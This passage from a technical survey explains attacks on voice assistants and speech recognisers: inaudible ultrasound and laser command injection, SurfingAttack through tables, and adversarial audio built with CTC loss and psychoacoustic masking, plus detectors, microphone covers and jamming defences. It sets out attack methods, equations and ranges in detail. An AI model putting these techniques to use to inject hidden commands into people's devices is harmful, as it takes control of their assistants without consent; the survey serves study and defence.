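where $T(f)$ is the quietest level people can hear at frequency $f$ and $L(f)$ is the total leak. The solution makes the gap as large as possible at the frequency where it is smallest.

The researchers built an array of 61 small loudspeakers, 30 for six bands of the voice and 31 for the carrier wave. Splitting the voice into bands reduced the leaked sound from almost 5 decibels above the threshold of hearing to 5 to 10 decibels below it. An Echo responded to about half of the wake words from 24 feet (7.3 metres), and a Samsung phone responded from up to 30 feet (9.1 metres). The amplifier supplied only 6 watts, so a stronger one could presumably reach further. The attack worked from outside a house with open windows but failed when the doors and windows were closed, which weakens the researchers' most alarming scenario,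 of an attacker controlling people's homes from a parked car.

An array of 61 loudspeakers with laboratory equipment is also hard to hide. Ning, He and colleagues (2025) reduced the number to 12 in *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials*. An acoustic metamaterial is a structure whose shape, rather than its material, controls how sound passes through it. Theirs is a 3D-printed block with a hole in the middle and a spiral channel around it. Audible sound takes paths of different lengths through the block and largely cancels out. The block also concentrates the ultrasound, making it 11 decibels louder in the researchers' simulation.

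The device runs on batteries and fits in a small travel bag. Across 12 phones and smart speakers it had an average range of 8.85 metres, with a success rate of 76%. The same loudspeakers without the block reached 2.72 metres. An iPhone 14 Pro carried out 90% of commands from 9.2 metres. The range fell to 6.2 metres when a person walked with the phone in their hand, and to 4.1 metres when they walked briskly with it in a pocket. Ning and colleagues report that the DolphinAttack group later reached 19.8 metres against an iPhone X, but with 40 loudspeakers, a signal generator and an external power supply.

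Ning and colleagues also tested whether people could hear their device. In a very quiet room, only a few of the 42 volunteers, aged 8 to 30, noticed anything, and only within half a metre. But the researchers acknowledge that some audible sound remains inside a beam about 12 degrees wide, probably because air distorts intense ultrasound. The attacker points this beam at the phone, so the phone's owner is the person most likely to be in it. Walls, windows and curtains obstruct the attack.

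### Through the table

Ultrasound travels through solids as well as air. In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) fixed a disc costing about $5 to the underside of a table. The disc changes shape when a voltage is applied, which sends ultrasonic waves along the tabletop to a phone lying on it. The phone's microphone recovers the command by the same squaring effect. Objects on the table do not block the waves, and the phone can face any direction.

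The attack worked on 15 of 17 phones and through metal, glass and fibreboard tables, three of the four kinds tested. On a metal table it reached 30 feet (9.1 metres), the length of the longest table the researchers could find. They also hid a microphone under the table so that they could hear the phone's replies and respond. The first command lowered the phone's volume enough that the owner was unlikely to notice the replies but the microphone could still pick them up. The researchers got a phone to read out a login code from a text message, and made a call in which a synthetic copy of the owner's voice spoke.

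The attacker must get to the table beforehand, and the owner must leave the phone on it unused. Some phones also check the speaker's voice, so the attacker may need a convincing imitation. A tablecloth may be enough protection. According to SciTechDaily, one of the researchers recommended it because vibrations pass poorly from a hard tabletop into soft woven fabric.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SUAD*, tried to overcome another limit, dispersion, in which different frequencies travel through a solid plate at different speeds. In their approximation, speed is proportional to the square root of frequency, so a component at 26 kHz travels about 4% faster than one at 24 kHz. Over a long enough distance, the parts of a command drift out of step. Their system uses six microphones to locate the phone from the sound of somebody putting it down. It then generates a command in the owner's voice,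 distorted in advance so that the table's dispersion roughly undoes the distortion.

On six phones, including a Galaxy S24, the new method's median success rate for activating the assistant was above 89.8%, compared with at most 74% for SurfingAttack. The new method reached between 1.13 and 1.58 metres depending on the table's material, and SurfingAttack between 0.45 and 1.10 metres. The SurfingAttack ranges are hard to reconcile with the 9 metres that Yan and colleagues reported. On steel, Liu and colleagues got SurfingAttack to work only up to 49 centimetres. The two groups may have used different power or thicknesses of metal, so the comparison shows that the new method did better under one set of conditions, but not which attack can reach further at its best. Liu and colleagues also trained their system on the same table materials they tested it on. On wood, even at the higher of two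 voltages, success fell from 84% through a 10-millimetre board to about 33% through a 20-millimetre one.

### Laser light and ordinary loudspeakers

A microphone can also respond to light. In *Light Commands* (2020), Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues aimed a laser at a device's microphone and varied the beam's brightness in step with a recorded command. The microphone produced an electrical signal as if it had picked up sound. According to Liu and colleagues, the attack has a range of 110 metres, far beyond any of the ultrasound attacks. Closing a window stopped Roy's ultrasound but would probably not stop a laser, because light passes through glass. The attacker needs equipment that Liu and colleagues describe as expensive and a clear line of sight to the microphone, so covering the microphone with anything opaque blocks the beam.

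Ultrasound attacks would spread much more easily if they worked through loudspeakers that people already own. Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2017 that an attacker could hide commands in an online video. But most phones play no more than 48,000 samples a second, so they cannot reproduce frequencies above 24 kHz, and their loudspeakers are often weak above 20 kHz.

Xia, Chen and Xu (2023) used slightly lower frequencies, known as near-ultrasound. Their attack, NUIT (Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan), uses a loudspeaker in the victim's surroundings to attack a microphone there. Ning, Wang and Tang (2025), in *METAGUARDIAN*, reproduced it at 18 kHz and reported a success rate of over 80% at 3.8 metres. Zhang and colleagues had expected carrier waves below 20 kHz to fail, because the low-pass filter would leave them in the recording. This may be less of a problem than they thought, since speech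 recognition software usually discards everything above 8 kHz. In 2026, researchers used near-ultrasound to deliver much longer prompts to language models.

Attacks that use lower frequencies are more likely to be heard, since children can often hear 18 kHz. Modulation also spreads the signal above and below the carrier frequency. With the simple method described above, speech 4 kHz wide on an 18 kHz carrier would reach down to 14 kHz, which most people can hear.

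### The trace that squaring leaves

The microphone distortion that makes ultrasonic commands work also leaves a trace in the recording. A command sent by ultrasound produces $v^2$ as well as the voice signal $v$, whereas ordinary speech is too quiet to produce much $v^2$. Software can look for this difference without any change to the microphone.

Zhang and colleagues were the first to try telling ultrasonic commands from audible ones, with a classifier that used 15 features of the sound. It correctly sorted all 14 test recordings, seven of audible commands and seven of ultrasonic ones. Every recording was of a synthetic voice saying "Hey Siri", so the test showed that the idea was worth pursuing but little more.

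Roy and colleagues worked out what the trace should look like. In the example with the 1 kHz tone, part of the constant offset comes from $v^2$, and its size depends on how loud the tone is. The loudness of speech changes several times a second, so the offset rises and falls with it. This produces a faint signal below about 20 Hz, where a human voice has almost no energy. Their detector combines three measurements:

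- how much energy the recording has below 50 Hz;
- how closely the changes in that energy follow the changes in the voice's fundamental frequency band;
- how lopsided the waveform is, since $v^2$ is never negative and pushes the peaks upwards.

Low-frequency energy alone had not been enough to detect attacks, because fans and wind also produce very low sounds and a quiet attack leaves little trace. Requiring the energy to follow the voice makes false alarms less likely and evasion harder. An attacker who knows about the detector could add low-frequency noise to hide the match with the voice, but this increases the energy, which is itself suspicious. The attacker could also try to cancel the trace by playing $-v^2$ as ordinary sound, but would need to know exactly how both this sound and the ultrasound change on their way to the microphone.

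Roy and colleagues tested the detector with such adaptive attacks, including several kinds of added noise. Overall, 97% of its alarms were correct, and it caught 98% of attacks. They acknowledged that they had no mathematical proof that a better-designed attack would fail.

Differences between microphones were the bigger problem. When Ning and colleagues, the group behind the metamaterial attack, rebuilt the detector, its success rate was over 90% on five phones but below 63.3% on four others, including an iPhone 14 Pro and a Pixel 3. They found the same problem in their work on microphone covers. When different devices recorded the same attack command, the measure of lopsidedness varied by about 81%, and the attack passed as genuine speech on three recent phones. The two papers share authors, who were promoting an attack and a rival defence, so an independent test would be useful. Still,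 the results count against Roy and colleagues' claim that their detector needed no retraining for each device.

Other defences compare several microphones. Air absorbs ultrasound faster than audible speech, so an ultrasonic command should weaken more than speech does between one side of a smart speaker and the other. Roy and colleagues found that this difference separated attacks from speech well, until they evened it out by aiming two ultrasound beams at the device from opposite sides. *EarArray: Defending against DolphinAttack via Acoustic Attenuation*, presented in 2021 by researchers including several of the DolphinAttack team, also relies on this weakening. The two-beam attack would be a natural test for it. Such methods also need the separate signal from each microphone, which smart speakers often do not make available to outside software.

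### Filters, covers and jamming

Detection may come too late if the assistant has already acted. A filter could instead remove the ultrasound, but it has to act before the distortion happens, whereas the usual low-pass filter acts afterward. Because the distortion squares the signal, the command weakens faster than the ultrasound carrying it, so the filter does not need to remove all of the ultrasound.

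Ning, Wang and Tang put such a filter outside the device, in a 3D-printed cover that fits over the microphone. The cover contains small cavities that absorb sound at particular frequencies, much as a bottle resonates at one pitch when someone blows across its neck. A single cavity covers a band only 1 to 2 kHz wide, so blocking everything from 16 to 40 kHz would normally take about 13 cavities. Three are enough when they are a tenth of a millimetre apart, because they then interact and each covers a band about four times as wide.

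The researchers tested the cover on nine phones and smart speakers against DolphinAttack, NUIT and the attack by Roy and colleagues. It blocked every attempt at the longest distances for which those attacks are known to work, and more than 93% from half a metre. Ordinary commands still got through. The evidence on lasers is less direct, because the researchers did not attempt the attack and only measured how much of a laser pointer's light passed through the cover. One drawback of the phone version is its size, 4 centimetres long and 1.5 centimetres high. The cover may also disable features that use ultrasound, such as gesture recognition, and it does not block commands sent by radio or magnetic fields.

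Another defence is to cancel the injected command. Zhang and colleagues proposed a circuit that would detect a modulated ultrasonic signal, recover the voice from it and subtract that voice from the recording. Later researchers used an extra array of loudspeakers to cancel the attack in the air, but Ning and colleagues consider such equipment too bulky and short-ranged for mobile use.

Liu and colleagues' defence needs only the phone's own loudspeaker, which continuously plays a specially computed noise at 18 kHz. Without an attack, the noise stays at that frequency and does not disturb the recogniser. During an attack, the microphone's distortion mixes the noise with the attacker's carrier wave and shifts the noise into the audible range, where it spoils the command. In tests at 50 centimetres, the defence blocked over 98% of attempts by DolphinAttack, SurfingAttack and the researchers'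 own attack method, while spoken wake words still worked.

By the arithmetic at the start of this section, the noise should end up at the difference between the attack's carrier frequency and 18 kHz. For an attack at 21 kHz that is 3 kHz, in the middle of the speech range, but for an attack at 40 kHz it is 22 kHz, which the filter removes. Yet Liu and colleagues report success above 98% at all the carrier frequencies they tried, so either these stayed fairly close to 18 kHz or the defence works partly by some other means. Some children would also hear a phone that plays 18 kHz all day.

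### Whether the microphones have changed

The simplest remedy would be a microphone that does not respond to ultrasound, which seems possible. Zhang and colleagues cited the iPhone 6 Plus as an example because it resisted their commands in 2017, except for the wake word at 2 centimetres. They did not establish why it did better, and the later iPhone 7 Plus was vulnerable.

It is unclear whether manufacturers have since changed their microphones because of these attacks. Any changes did not protect every later model, since the 2025 experiments succeeded against an iPhone 14 Pro, a fifth-generation Echo Dot and a Galaxy S24. Those experiments cannot show whether newer devices are harder to attack than those of 2017, because the attack equipment also improved. Finding out would require testing old and new devices with the same loudspeaker at the same distance.

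Manufacturers also have reasons not to change the hardware. A phone's microphone usually comes as a sealed component, so adding a filter before its amplifier means redesigning the part. And some devices use their microphones to pick up ultrasound, for example to detect whether somebody is nearby.

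## 2017–2018: Altering a recording so that it transcribes as any chosen sentence

While some researchers were exploiting the microphone with ultrasound and lasers, others attacked the recogniser's model. They slightly changed the samples of an ordinary recording so that the model transcribed words nobody had said. Speech recognition's switch to neural networks made this practical.

Sphinx, which Carlini and colleagues attacked in 2016, compared sound with stored patterns. Newer systems replaced most of the separately designed parts with a neural network that learns to turn sound into letters. According to *Deep Speech 2* (2015), building such recognisers for English and Mandarin took essentially no expert knowledge of either language. The University of Edinburgh's *End-to-end systems 1* describes Deep Speech 2's predecessor, Deep Speech. The features of the sound pass through three ordinary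 layers and then a recurrent layer, which carries information along the recording in both directions. For each slice of the recording, the network outputs a probability for every letter, the space, the apostrophe and a blank.

To compute the gradient, a program traces this calculation backwards from the output to each sample of the waveform. Developers use the same technique to train a model, keeping the recording fixed and adjusting the model's parameters to make the right text more likely. The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* explains that an attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the recording to make a chosen wrong text more likely. In a five-second clip at 16,000 samples a second, the attacker has 80,000 numbers to adjust.

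### Why speech was harder than images

Researchers had been fooling image classifiers this way since 2013. A typical classifier takes a fixed number of pixels and picks one label from a fixed list, so the attacker only has to raise the probability of one label. A speech recogniser takes a recording of any length and can output any string of letters. Nobody has marked which part of the recording corresponds to which letter, so an attacker who wants the transcript "open" does not know where to put the "p".

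Abdullah and colleagues describe further obstacles. Most image classifiers work on raw pixels, but a speech recogniser usually computes hand-designed features first, and the attacker has to work back through them. In a recurrent network, changing one slice of audio also affects the output for others. The gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control when traced back through a long recording. The decoder that turns probabilities into words is a search procedure, which has no gradient.

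### Houdini

Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, attacked a recogniser modelled on Deep Speech 2. They wanted to raise its word error rate, but that rate jumps when a word changes and stays flat in between, so it gives the attacker no direction to follow. Their solution was to multiply it by something smooth:

$$\bar{\ell}_H = P_{\gamma \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)}\big[\,g(x,y) - g(x,\hat{y}) < \gamma\,\big]\cdot \ell(\hat{y}, y)$$

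Here $y$ is the correct transcript of the recording $x$, $\hat{y}$ is the transcript the model predicts, $g$ is the score the model gives each transcript, and $\ell$ is the word error rate. The first factor is the chance that a random number $\gamma$ from the standard bell curve exceeds the correct transcript's lead in score over the predicted one. If the correct transcript leads by 2, the factor is about 2%, and if it trails by 2, about 98%. The factor changes gradually as the sound changes, so it has a gradient.

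The model's word error rate on clean speech was 12%. With the smallest perturbations tested, an attack using the model's own training loss raised the rate to 20%, and Houdini raised it to about 46%. Cisse and colleagues also played about 100 people two versions of a clip, then repeated one and asked which it was. The result was 53.73%, against 50% for guessing, and the researchers concluded that people could not tell the versions apart. If the figure is a share of the 900 or more answers collected, guessing would produce such a gap only about one time in forty. Even so, the difference was clearly very hard to hear.

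Cisse and colleagues then played some of the clips to an Android phone running Google Voice, whose model they did not know. Google Voice transcribed a sentence beginning "Her bearing was graceful and animated" as "Mary was grateful then admitted". This suggests that an untargeted attack can transfer, but they showed only a few examples and did not compare them with ordinary noise of the same loudness.

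Houdini could not yet produce a transcript of the attacker's choice. When the target sounded very different from the original, the model made mistakes but did not output the target. Even when the target sounded similar, the output only approximated it. For example, an attempt to turn "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" into "a green thank saint frenzier" produced "a green thanked saint fredstus savia".

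### CTC loss, with a two-letter word

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, overcame this limit with the same loss function that the recogniser's developers used to train it. In the slides for their talk, they call this the only change needed to apply image attacks to speech.

The function is connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which measures how far a recogniser's output is from a given text without requiring anyone to label which slice holds which letter. Hannun (2017) explains in *Sequence Modeling With CTC* that the method adds up the probabilities of all possible alignments, which are the different ways of spreading the text over the slices. As in the earlier "lock" example, the decoder merges repeated letters and then drops the blanks, so a blank between the two l's in "hello" keeps them separate.

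Suppose a recording of "go" has only three slices, and the attacker wants the transcript "no". These invented probabilities show what the model might output, with a dash for the blank:

| | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| n | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| o | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| – | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Exactly five alignments collapse to "no". The probability of each is the product of its three entries. The last column gives the products after the attacker alters the sound so that "g" and "n" swap probabilities in the first slice.

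| Alignment | Calculation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| n n o | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.6 | 0.012 | 0.030 |
| n o o | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.060 | 0.150 |
| – n o | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.6 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| n – o | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.036 | 0.090 |
| n o – | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| Total | | 0.140 | 0.332 |

The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of the total:

$$\text{CTC loss} = -\log \sum_{\pi}\prod_i y^i_{\pi_i}$$

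where $\pi$ runs over the alignments of the target text and $y^i_{\pi_i}$ is the probability in slice $i$ of the symbol that $\pi$ puts there. The change lowers the loss for "no" from 1.97 to 1.10. It also lowers the probability of "go" from 0.332 to 0.140, so the transcript becomes "no".

With 100 slices and 50 letters, there are around $10^{40}$ alignments, too many to list. But many share their beginnings, so a standard algorithm can merge these and compute the total quickly. The loss has a gradient because it consists of sums and products followed by a logarithm, so the attacker never has to decide where the "n" should go.

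### The search for the smallest change

Carlini and Wagner wanted the quietest perturbation $\delta$ that makes the recogniser's transcript $C$ of the host clip $x$ equal to the target text $t$:

$$\text{minimise } \text{dB}_x(\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) = t$$

They measured loudness by the largest single sample:

$$\text{dB}_x(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|\delta_i|}{\max_i|x_i|}$$

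Samples in the audio files are whole numbers between about −32,800 and 32,800. If the host clip peaks at 8,000 and the perturbation at 200, the ratio of the perturbation's peak to the clip's is 0.025, and the distortion is about −32 dB. A more negative number means a quieter perturbation relative to the clip, and each 20 dB decrease makes that ratio ten times smaller.

A program cannot solve the problem in this form by following a gradient, because a transcript either matches the target or does not. Carlini and Wagner replaced the strict condition with the CTC loss, and put a ceiling $\tau$ on the distortion:

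$$\text{minimise } \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot \text{CTC loss}(x+\delta,\,t) \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{dB}_x(\delta)\le\tau$$

The first term is the total energy of the change, and $c$ sets how much the transcript matters relative to it. The search goes as follows:

1. Start with a high ceiling.
2. Run the whole altered clip through the recogniser and compute the loss.
3. Trace the loss back to every sample and move all the samples slightly in the direction that reduces the total being minimised.
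4. Repeat until the transcript matches the target exactly, then lower the ceiling and continue.
5. When the search finds no solution under the new ceiling, keep the quietest one found so far.

They also added slight random noise during the search so that the altered recording would still transcribe as the chosen sentence after its samples were rounded to whole numbers. Computing one clip took about an hour on one graphics card, but computing ten together took only a few minutes per clip.

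Producing a chosen transcript required adjusting the recording repeatedly. A single step along the gradient is often enough to fool an image classifier, but on speech, one large step lowered the loss at first, and the loss then levelled off well short of the target. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the feature calculation and the many rounds of recurrent processing, which make the output a highly nonlinear function of the audio samples. A single step could still cause a wrong transcript when the attacker did not need a particular sentence.

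### Results on Mozilla DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source version of Deep Speech. They took 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection and chose ten wrong transcripts at random as targets for each. All 1,000 attempts succeeded, with every letter and space matching the target. In an example on the web page accompanying *Audio Adversarial Examples*, a voice says "without the dataset the article is useless" and DeepSpeech transcribes it as "okay google browse to evil dot com". The test did not involve Google's assistant, and neither did the 2016 test on Sphinx.

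| Task | Mean distortion | Peak of the change, relative to the clip's peak |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to another sentence | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| The same, with the improved loss described below | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Speech to text at 50 characters a second | −18 dB | 12.6% |
| Music to a sentence | −20 dB | 10% |
| Speech to silence | Below −45 dB | Under 0.6% |

Individual results varied widely around the averages. For the first task, Carlini and Wagner give a 95% range of −15 to −45 dB, and at −15 dB the peak amplitude of the change is 18% of the clip's. Each extra character in the target added about 0.1 dB to the change, and longer host clips were easier to alter.

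The improved loss deals with a weakness of CTC loss, which keeps rewarding changes that are no longer needed. In the example above, "n" already leads in the first slice after the change, but the loss would still fall if its probability rose from 0.5 to 0.9. Carlini and Wagner therefore took the alignment $\pi$ that the first attack had found and penalised only the slices where the wanted symbol was not yet ahead:

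$$\ell_i = \max\Big(\max_{s\neq\pi_i} f^i_s - f^i_{\pi_i},\; 0\Big)$$

Here $f^i_s$ is the model's output for symbol $s$ in slice $i$. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would penalise the attack for succeeding.) They also gave each slice its own weight, because some letters were harder to produce than others. This made the changes 7 dB quieter, but the clips worked reliably only with a greedy decoder, which takes the most likely symbol in each slice. With beam search, which compares many alignments, the transcripts often moved closer to the target without matching it.

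The limit is 50 characters a second because DeepSpeech divides each second of audio into 50 slices, and each slice can supply at most one character. The Register's *Audio tweaked just 0.1% to fool speech recognition engines* mistook the figure for the speed at which the attack runs, which is far slower. The limit is high enough for an attacker to hide much more text than the speaker says. In their talk, Carlini and Wagner played a sentence about people staring at a table, altered so that DeepSpeech transcribed the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, a passage more than three times as long.

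The music test used five-second classical clips containing no speech. In one demonstration, part of a Bach cello suite transcribes as "speech can be embedded in music". A listener might wonder how a voice assistant would interpret a strange spoken sentence, but has little reason to wonder this about cello music.

The attack can also make speech disappear from a transcript, which took the smallest changes. Carlini and Wagner think this partly explains why longer host clips are easier to attack, because the search can silence the sounds it does not need and reuse the rest. The Gradient described a hypothetical device that would hum in the corner of a room and hide conversations from automated surveillance. But this method has to compute a new perturbation for each recording, so it could not protect live speech.

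### What "99.9% similar" measures

The paper's abstract describes the altered recordings as "over 99.9% similar" to the originals. Carlini and Wagner never define the figure, but it fits their average distortion, −31 dB, if it refers to power. At −31 dB, the change's peak amplitude is 2.8% of the original clip's. Power depends on the square of amplitude, and 2.8% squared is about 0.08%, which leaves 99.92%. The Register reported that the attack changes the waveform by 0.1% and that a human would not notice. The waveform changes by much more than 0.1%, and the size of the change doesn't establish whether people notice it.

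The decibel measure compares the loudest moment of the change with the loudest moment of the clip, even if these are seconds apart. Like the signal-to-noise ratio, it doesn't account for masking. This kind of search tends to spread the change evenly, including over pauses. In the example with peaks of 200 and 8,000, the original samples might stay within 50 during a pause. The change could then be four times as large as the original sound there.

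Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested whether people could hear the alterations. They used the 2018 method to make new clips against Lingvo, a different recogniser, and recruited 80 listeners online. When played a single altered clip, 66% heard some background noise, compared with 19% for unaltered speech. When given an altered clip and its original, listeners correctly picked the original 82% of the time. They judged such pairs identical 24% of the time, compared with 85% when the two clips were the same.

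These listeners wore headphones and could replay the clips, and changes made against DeepSpeech may have been louder or quieter. Even so, the results mean that the method cannot be called inaudible in general. They do not show that listeners would suspect an attack, since someone who notices a faint hiss may blame the recording.

Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, also criticise the decibel measure. On their demonstration page, they describe changes at about −32 dB as easily detectable, although earlier researchers had treated anything below that level as acceptable. By their own measure, the −32 dB example is at only −7 dB. Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, found that a more powerful perturbation can sound better. Moving the change to where the speech would mask it lowered the signal-to-noise ratio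 from 27.9 to 24.1 decibels, but raised an automatic estimate of perceived quality from 3.3 to 4.0, out of a maximum of 4.5.

### Known models and undamaged files

Carlini and Wagner worked in the white-box setting. This was realistic for DeepSpeech, which anyone could download, but not for Siri or Alexa. They expected black-box attacks to follow, as had happened with images, and left open whether their clips would transfer to other models. Later researchers attacked commercial systems by sending them many queries.

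The clips were also fragile. Random noise too faint to change the transcript of ordinary speech undid the attack. Carlini and Wagner made clips that survived such noise by including it in the search, but this raised the distortion by about 10 dB, roughly tripling the peak amplitude of the change. Making clips that survived MP3 compression raised the distortion by about 15 dB.

The clips also did not work over the air. Qin and colleagues later tested clips made with the 2018 method in simulations of 100 rooms, and none produced the target sentence. In 2018 the attack therefore mainly threatened people who fed audio files from strangers into a recogniser whose parameters were public. CommanderSong, from the same year, worked through a loudspeaker, but its changes were much easier to hear.

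## 2018–2020: Keeping the changes below hearing and making them survive a room

The recordings that Carlini and Wagner altered in 2018 were often audibly noisy and did not work over the air. Over the next two years, several groups worked on one of these problems, and a few worked on both. Each problem proved largely solvable alone, but solving both in the same clip was much harder because a perturbation generally has to be louder to work when played in a room.

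### Computing what a sound can hide

Carlini and Wagner's limit on loudness was the same throughout a clip. A masking threshold instead varies with the slice and the frequency, because it depends on what the host clip can cover there. Qin and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Cut the clip into overlapping slices of 2,048 samples and measure the power at each frequency, in decibels, on a scale that puts the loudest at 96.
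2. Find the maskers. These are peaks that a person could hear in silence and that are louder than anything within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides most of the range of hearing into 24 bands that match how the ear separates pitches.
3. Work out how much each masker hides at its own frequency and on either side.
4. Combine the contributions of all the maskers with the threshold of hearing in silence.

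For step 3, take a masker with level $P$ at position $b_m$ on the Bark scale. At position $b$ it hides sounds up to

$$T = P - 6.025 - 0.275\,b_m + S$$

where $S$ describes how masking fades with distance:

$$S = \begin{cases} 27\,(b-b_m) & \text{below the masker} \\ \big(-27 + 0.37\max(P-40,\,0)\big)(b-b_m) & \text{above it}\end{cases}$$

Step 4 converts the decibels to power, adds them up and converts back. With $Q$ as the threshold in silence,

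$$\theta = 10\log_{10}\Big(10^{Q/10} + \sum_j 10^{T_j/10}\Big)$$

For example, a 1,000 Hz tone at 70 decibels lies at about 8.5 Bark. It hides sounds of up to 62 decibels at its own frequency, up to 46 decibels one Bark higher (about 1,170 Hz), and only up to 35 decibels one Bark lower (about 850 Hz). In silence, a person could hear a 1,000 Hz tone at about 3 decibels. An attacker can therefore hide much louder changes near a loud sound than in a pause, and louder changes above the sound's pitch than below it.

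### Searching under the threshold

In 2018 Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, built such thresholds into an attack on Kaldi, an open-source recogniser. Kaldi uses a neural network to estimate which speech sound each slice contains, and a separate search to turn the estimates into words. The researchers took their thresholds from MP3 compression. If $H(t,k)$ is the threshold in slice $t$ at frequency $k$, and $D(t,k)$ is the level of the change there, the remaining margin is

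$$\Phi(t,k) = H(t,k) - D(t,k) + \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is an extra allowance in decibels. At every step, the program multiplies the gradient by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on this margin. Where the margin is used up, the factor is 0 and the search has to make its changes elsewhere.

The researchers also improved the timing, using Kaldi's tool for matching a text to a recording to find where in the host clip each sound of the target text would fit best. They tested the parts of the method on 70 speech clips, with an allowance of 20 decibels. Without thresholds, the transcripts' word error rate against the target text was 1.4%. The thresholds raised it to 64%, and better timing brought it down to 36%. Their estimate of the audible noise fell from 11.6 decibels to 7.0 and then to 5.5. Longer searches recovered most of the lost accuracy. With up to 5,000 steps, the attack failed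 on 2 to 9 of every 100 random pairs of clip and target, depending on the host clip and the allowance.

In a soundproof room, 22 listeners with headphones transcribed original and altered clips. Their error rates were almost identical, 12.59% and 12.61%, and nobody wrote down any of the hidden text apart from short words such as "is" that the original also contained. This shows that the hidden text was unintelligible, but a listener could transcribe the speech perfectly and still hear a hiss, so a second test measured sound quality. Thirty people rated several versions of each clip from 0 to 100, and the researchers discarded the ratings of three who failed a standard check. The masked versions scored higher than the unmasked ones but usually lower than the original. They often came close to the original only for one recording of birdsong.

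Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a recogniser in which a single neural network produces the whole transcript. They penalised only the part of the perturbation that rose above the threshold:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{net}}\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) + \alpha \cdot \text{mean}_k \max\big(p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\; 0\big)$$

Here $\ell_{\text{net}}$ measures how far the transcript is from the target, $p_\delta(k)$ is the level of the perturbation at frequency $k$, and $\theta_x(k)$ is the masking threshold of the host clip. Minimising both terms from the start worked badly, because it is hard to push a large perturbation below the threshold while also fooling the network. The program therefore began by using the 2018 method to find a small perturbation that worked. It then dropped the limit on loudness and reduced the audible part of the perturbation, raising $\alpha$ while the attack succeeded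 and lowering it when the attack failed.

Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 altered clips as exactly the target sentence, but only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake. In a study with 80 listeners, 23% of answers reported noise in a masked clip, not significantly more than for unaltered speech. When listeners could compare a masked clip with its original, they picked the original 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

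Both groups fed their clips to recognisers as files. Masking also has a drawback for the attacker, because a recogniser does not need sounds that people cannot hear, and later defences tried to filter out those sounds.

### What a room does to a sound

Sound reaches a microphone directly and then again after bouncing off walls, floor and furniture. If a loudspeaker plays a single click, the microphone picks up the click followed by its echoes. This pattern is the impulse response of the room, for those positions of loudspeaker and microphone. A recording is a long series of clicks of different strengths, and each brings its own echoes, so the microphone receives

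$$(x * h)(n) = \sum_{m=0}^{M-1} h(m)\,x(n-m)$$

where $h(m)$ is the strength of the echo that arrives $m$ samples late. This operation is called convolution.

An echo can strengthen one frequency and nearly cancel another. Suppose room A has a single echo that is 80% as strong as the direct sound, travels 34 centimetres further and arrives 1 millisecond later. A 1,000 Hz tone repeats every millisecond, so its echo arrives in step and the combined sound is 1.8 times as strong as the direct sound. In room B, an equally strong echo travels 51 centimetres further and arrives 1.5 milliseconds late, exactly out of step with the same tone, which reduces the strength to 0.2. The echo of a 2,000 Hz tone arrives in step in both rooms.

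Suppose a recogniser changes a letter once its score reaches 18. The score is twice the received strength at 1,000 Hz plus the received strength at 2,000 Hz.

| Perturbation | Score in room A | Score in room B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Hz, strength 5 | 2 × 5 × 1.8 = 18 | 2 × 5 × 0.2 = 2 |
| 1,000 Hz, strength 45 | 2 × 45 × 1.8 = 162 | 2 × 45 × 0.2 = 18 |
| 2,000 Hz, strength 10 | 10 × 1.8 = 18 | 10 × 1.8 = 18 |

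An attacker who tunes the perturbation only to room A picks the tone in the first row, the quietest that works there, but it fails in room B. It would have to be nine times as strong to work in both rooms. An attacker who considers both rooms from the start can choose the 2,000 Hz tone, which works in both at twice the original strength of the tone tuned to room A.

Chen, Shangguan and colleagues (2020), in *Metamorph*, measured how much of the damage comes from echoes and how much from the equipment. They played clips made with the 2018 method in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb sound. Even from half a metre away, every transcript contained wrong letters, because microphones respond more strongly to some frequencies than to others. Between 2 and 4 kHz, the response of an iPhone 8 varied by 6 decibels and that of a Galaxy S7 by 3. But the phones' responses were similar overall,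 so an attacker could allow for them without knowing which phone the victim had. Echoes were less predictable. At half a metre, the direct sound dominated, and an office, a corridor and a home altered it in much the same way. At 8 metres, the echoes were relatively stronger, and the office and the corridor altered the sound quite differently.

These measurements also help in judging the attack by Szurley and Kolter, who tested their perturbations over the air only in an anechoic chamber. In *IMPERIO*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019) dismiss that test as equivalent to feeding the audio file directly to the recognizer. The test was harder than that, because the playback and recording equipment alone could break an attack, but the chamber lacked the echoes that make attacks difficult in ordinary rooms.

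### One perturbation for many rooms

An attacker who knew the victim's impulse response could simply include it in the search, but measuring it usually means entering the room or hacking the device first. The alternative is to look for a perturbation that works on average across many rooms:

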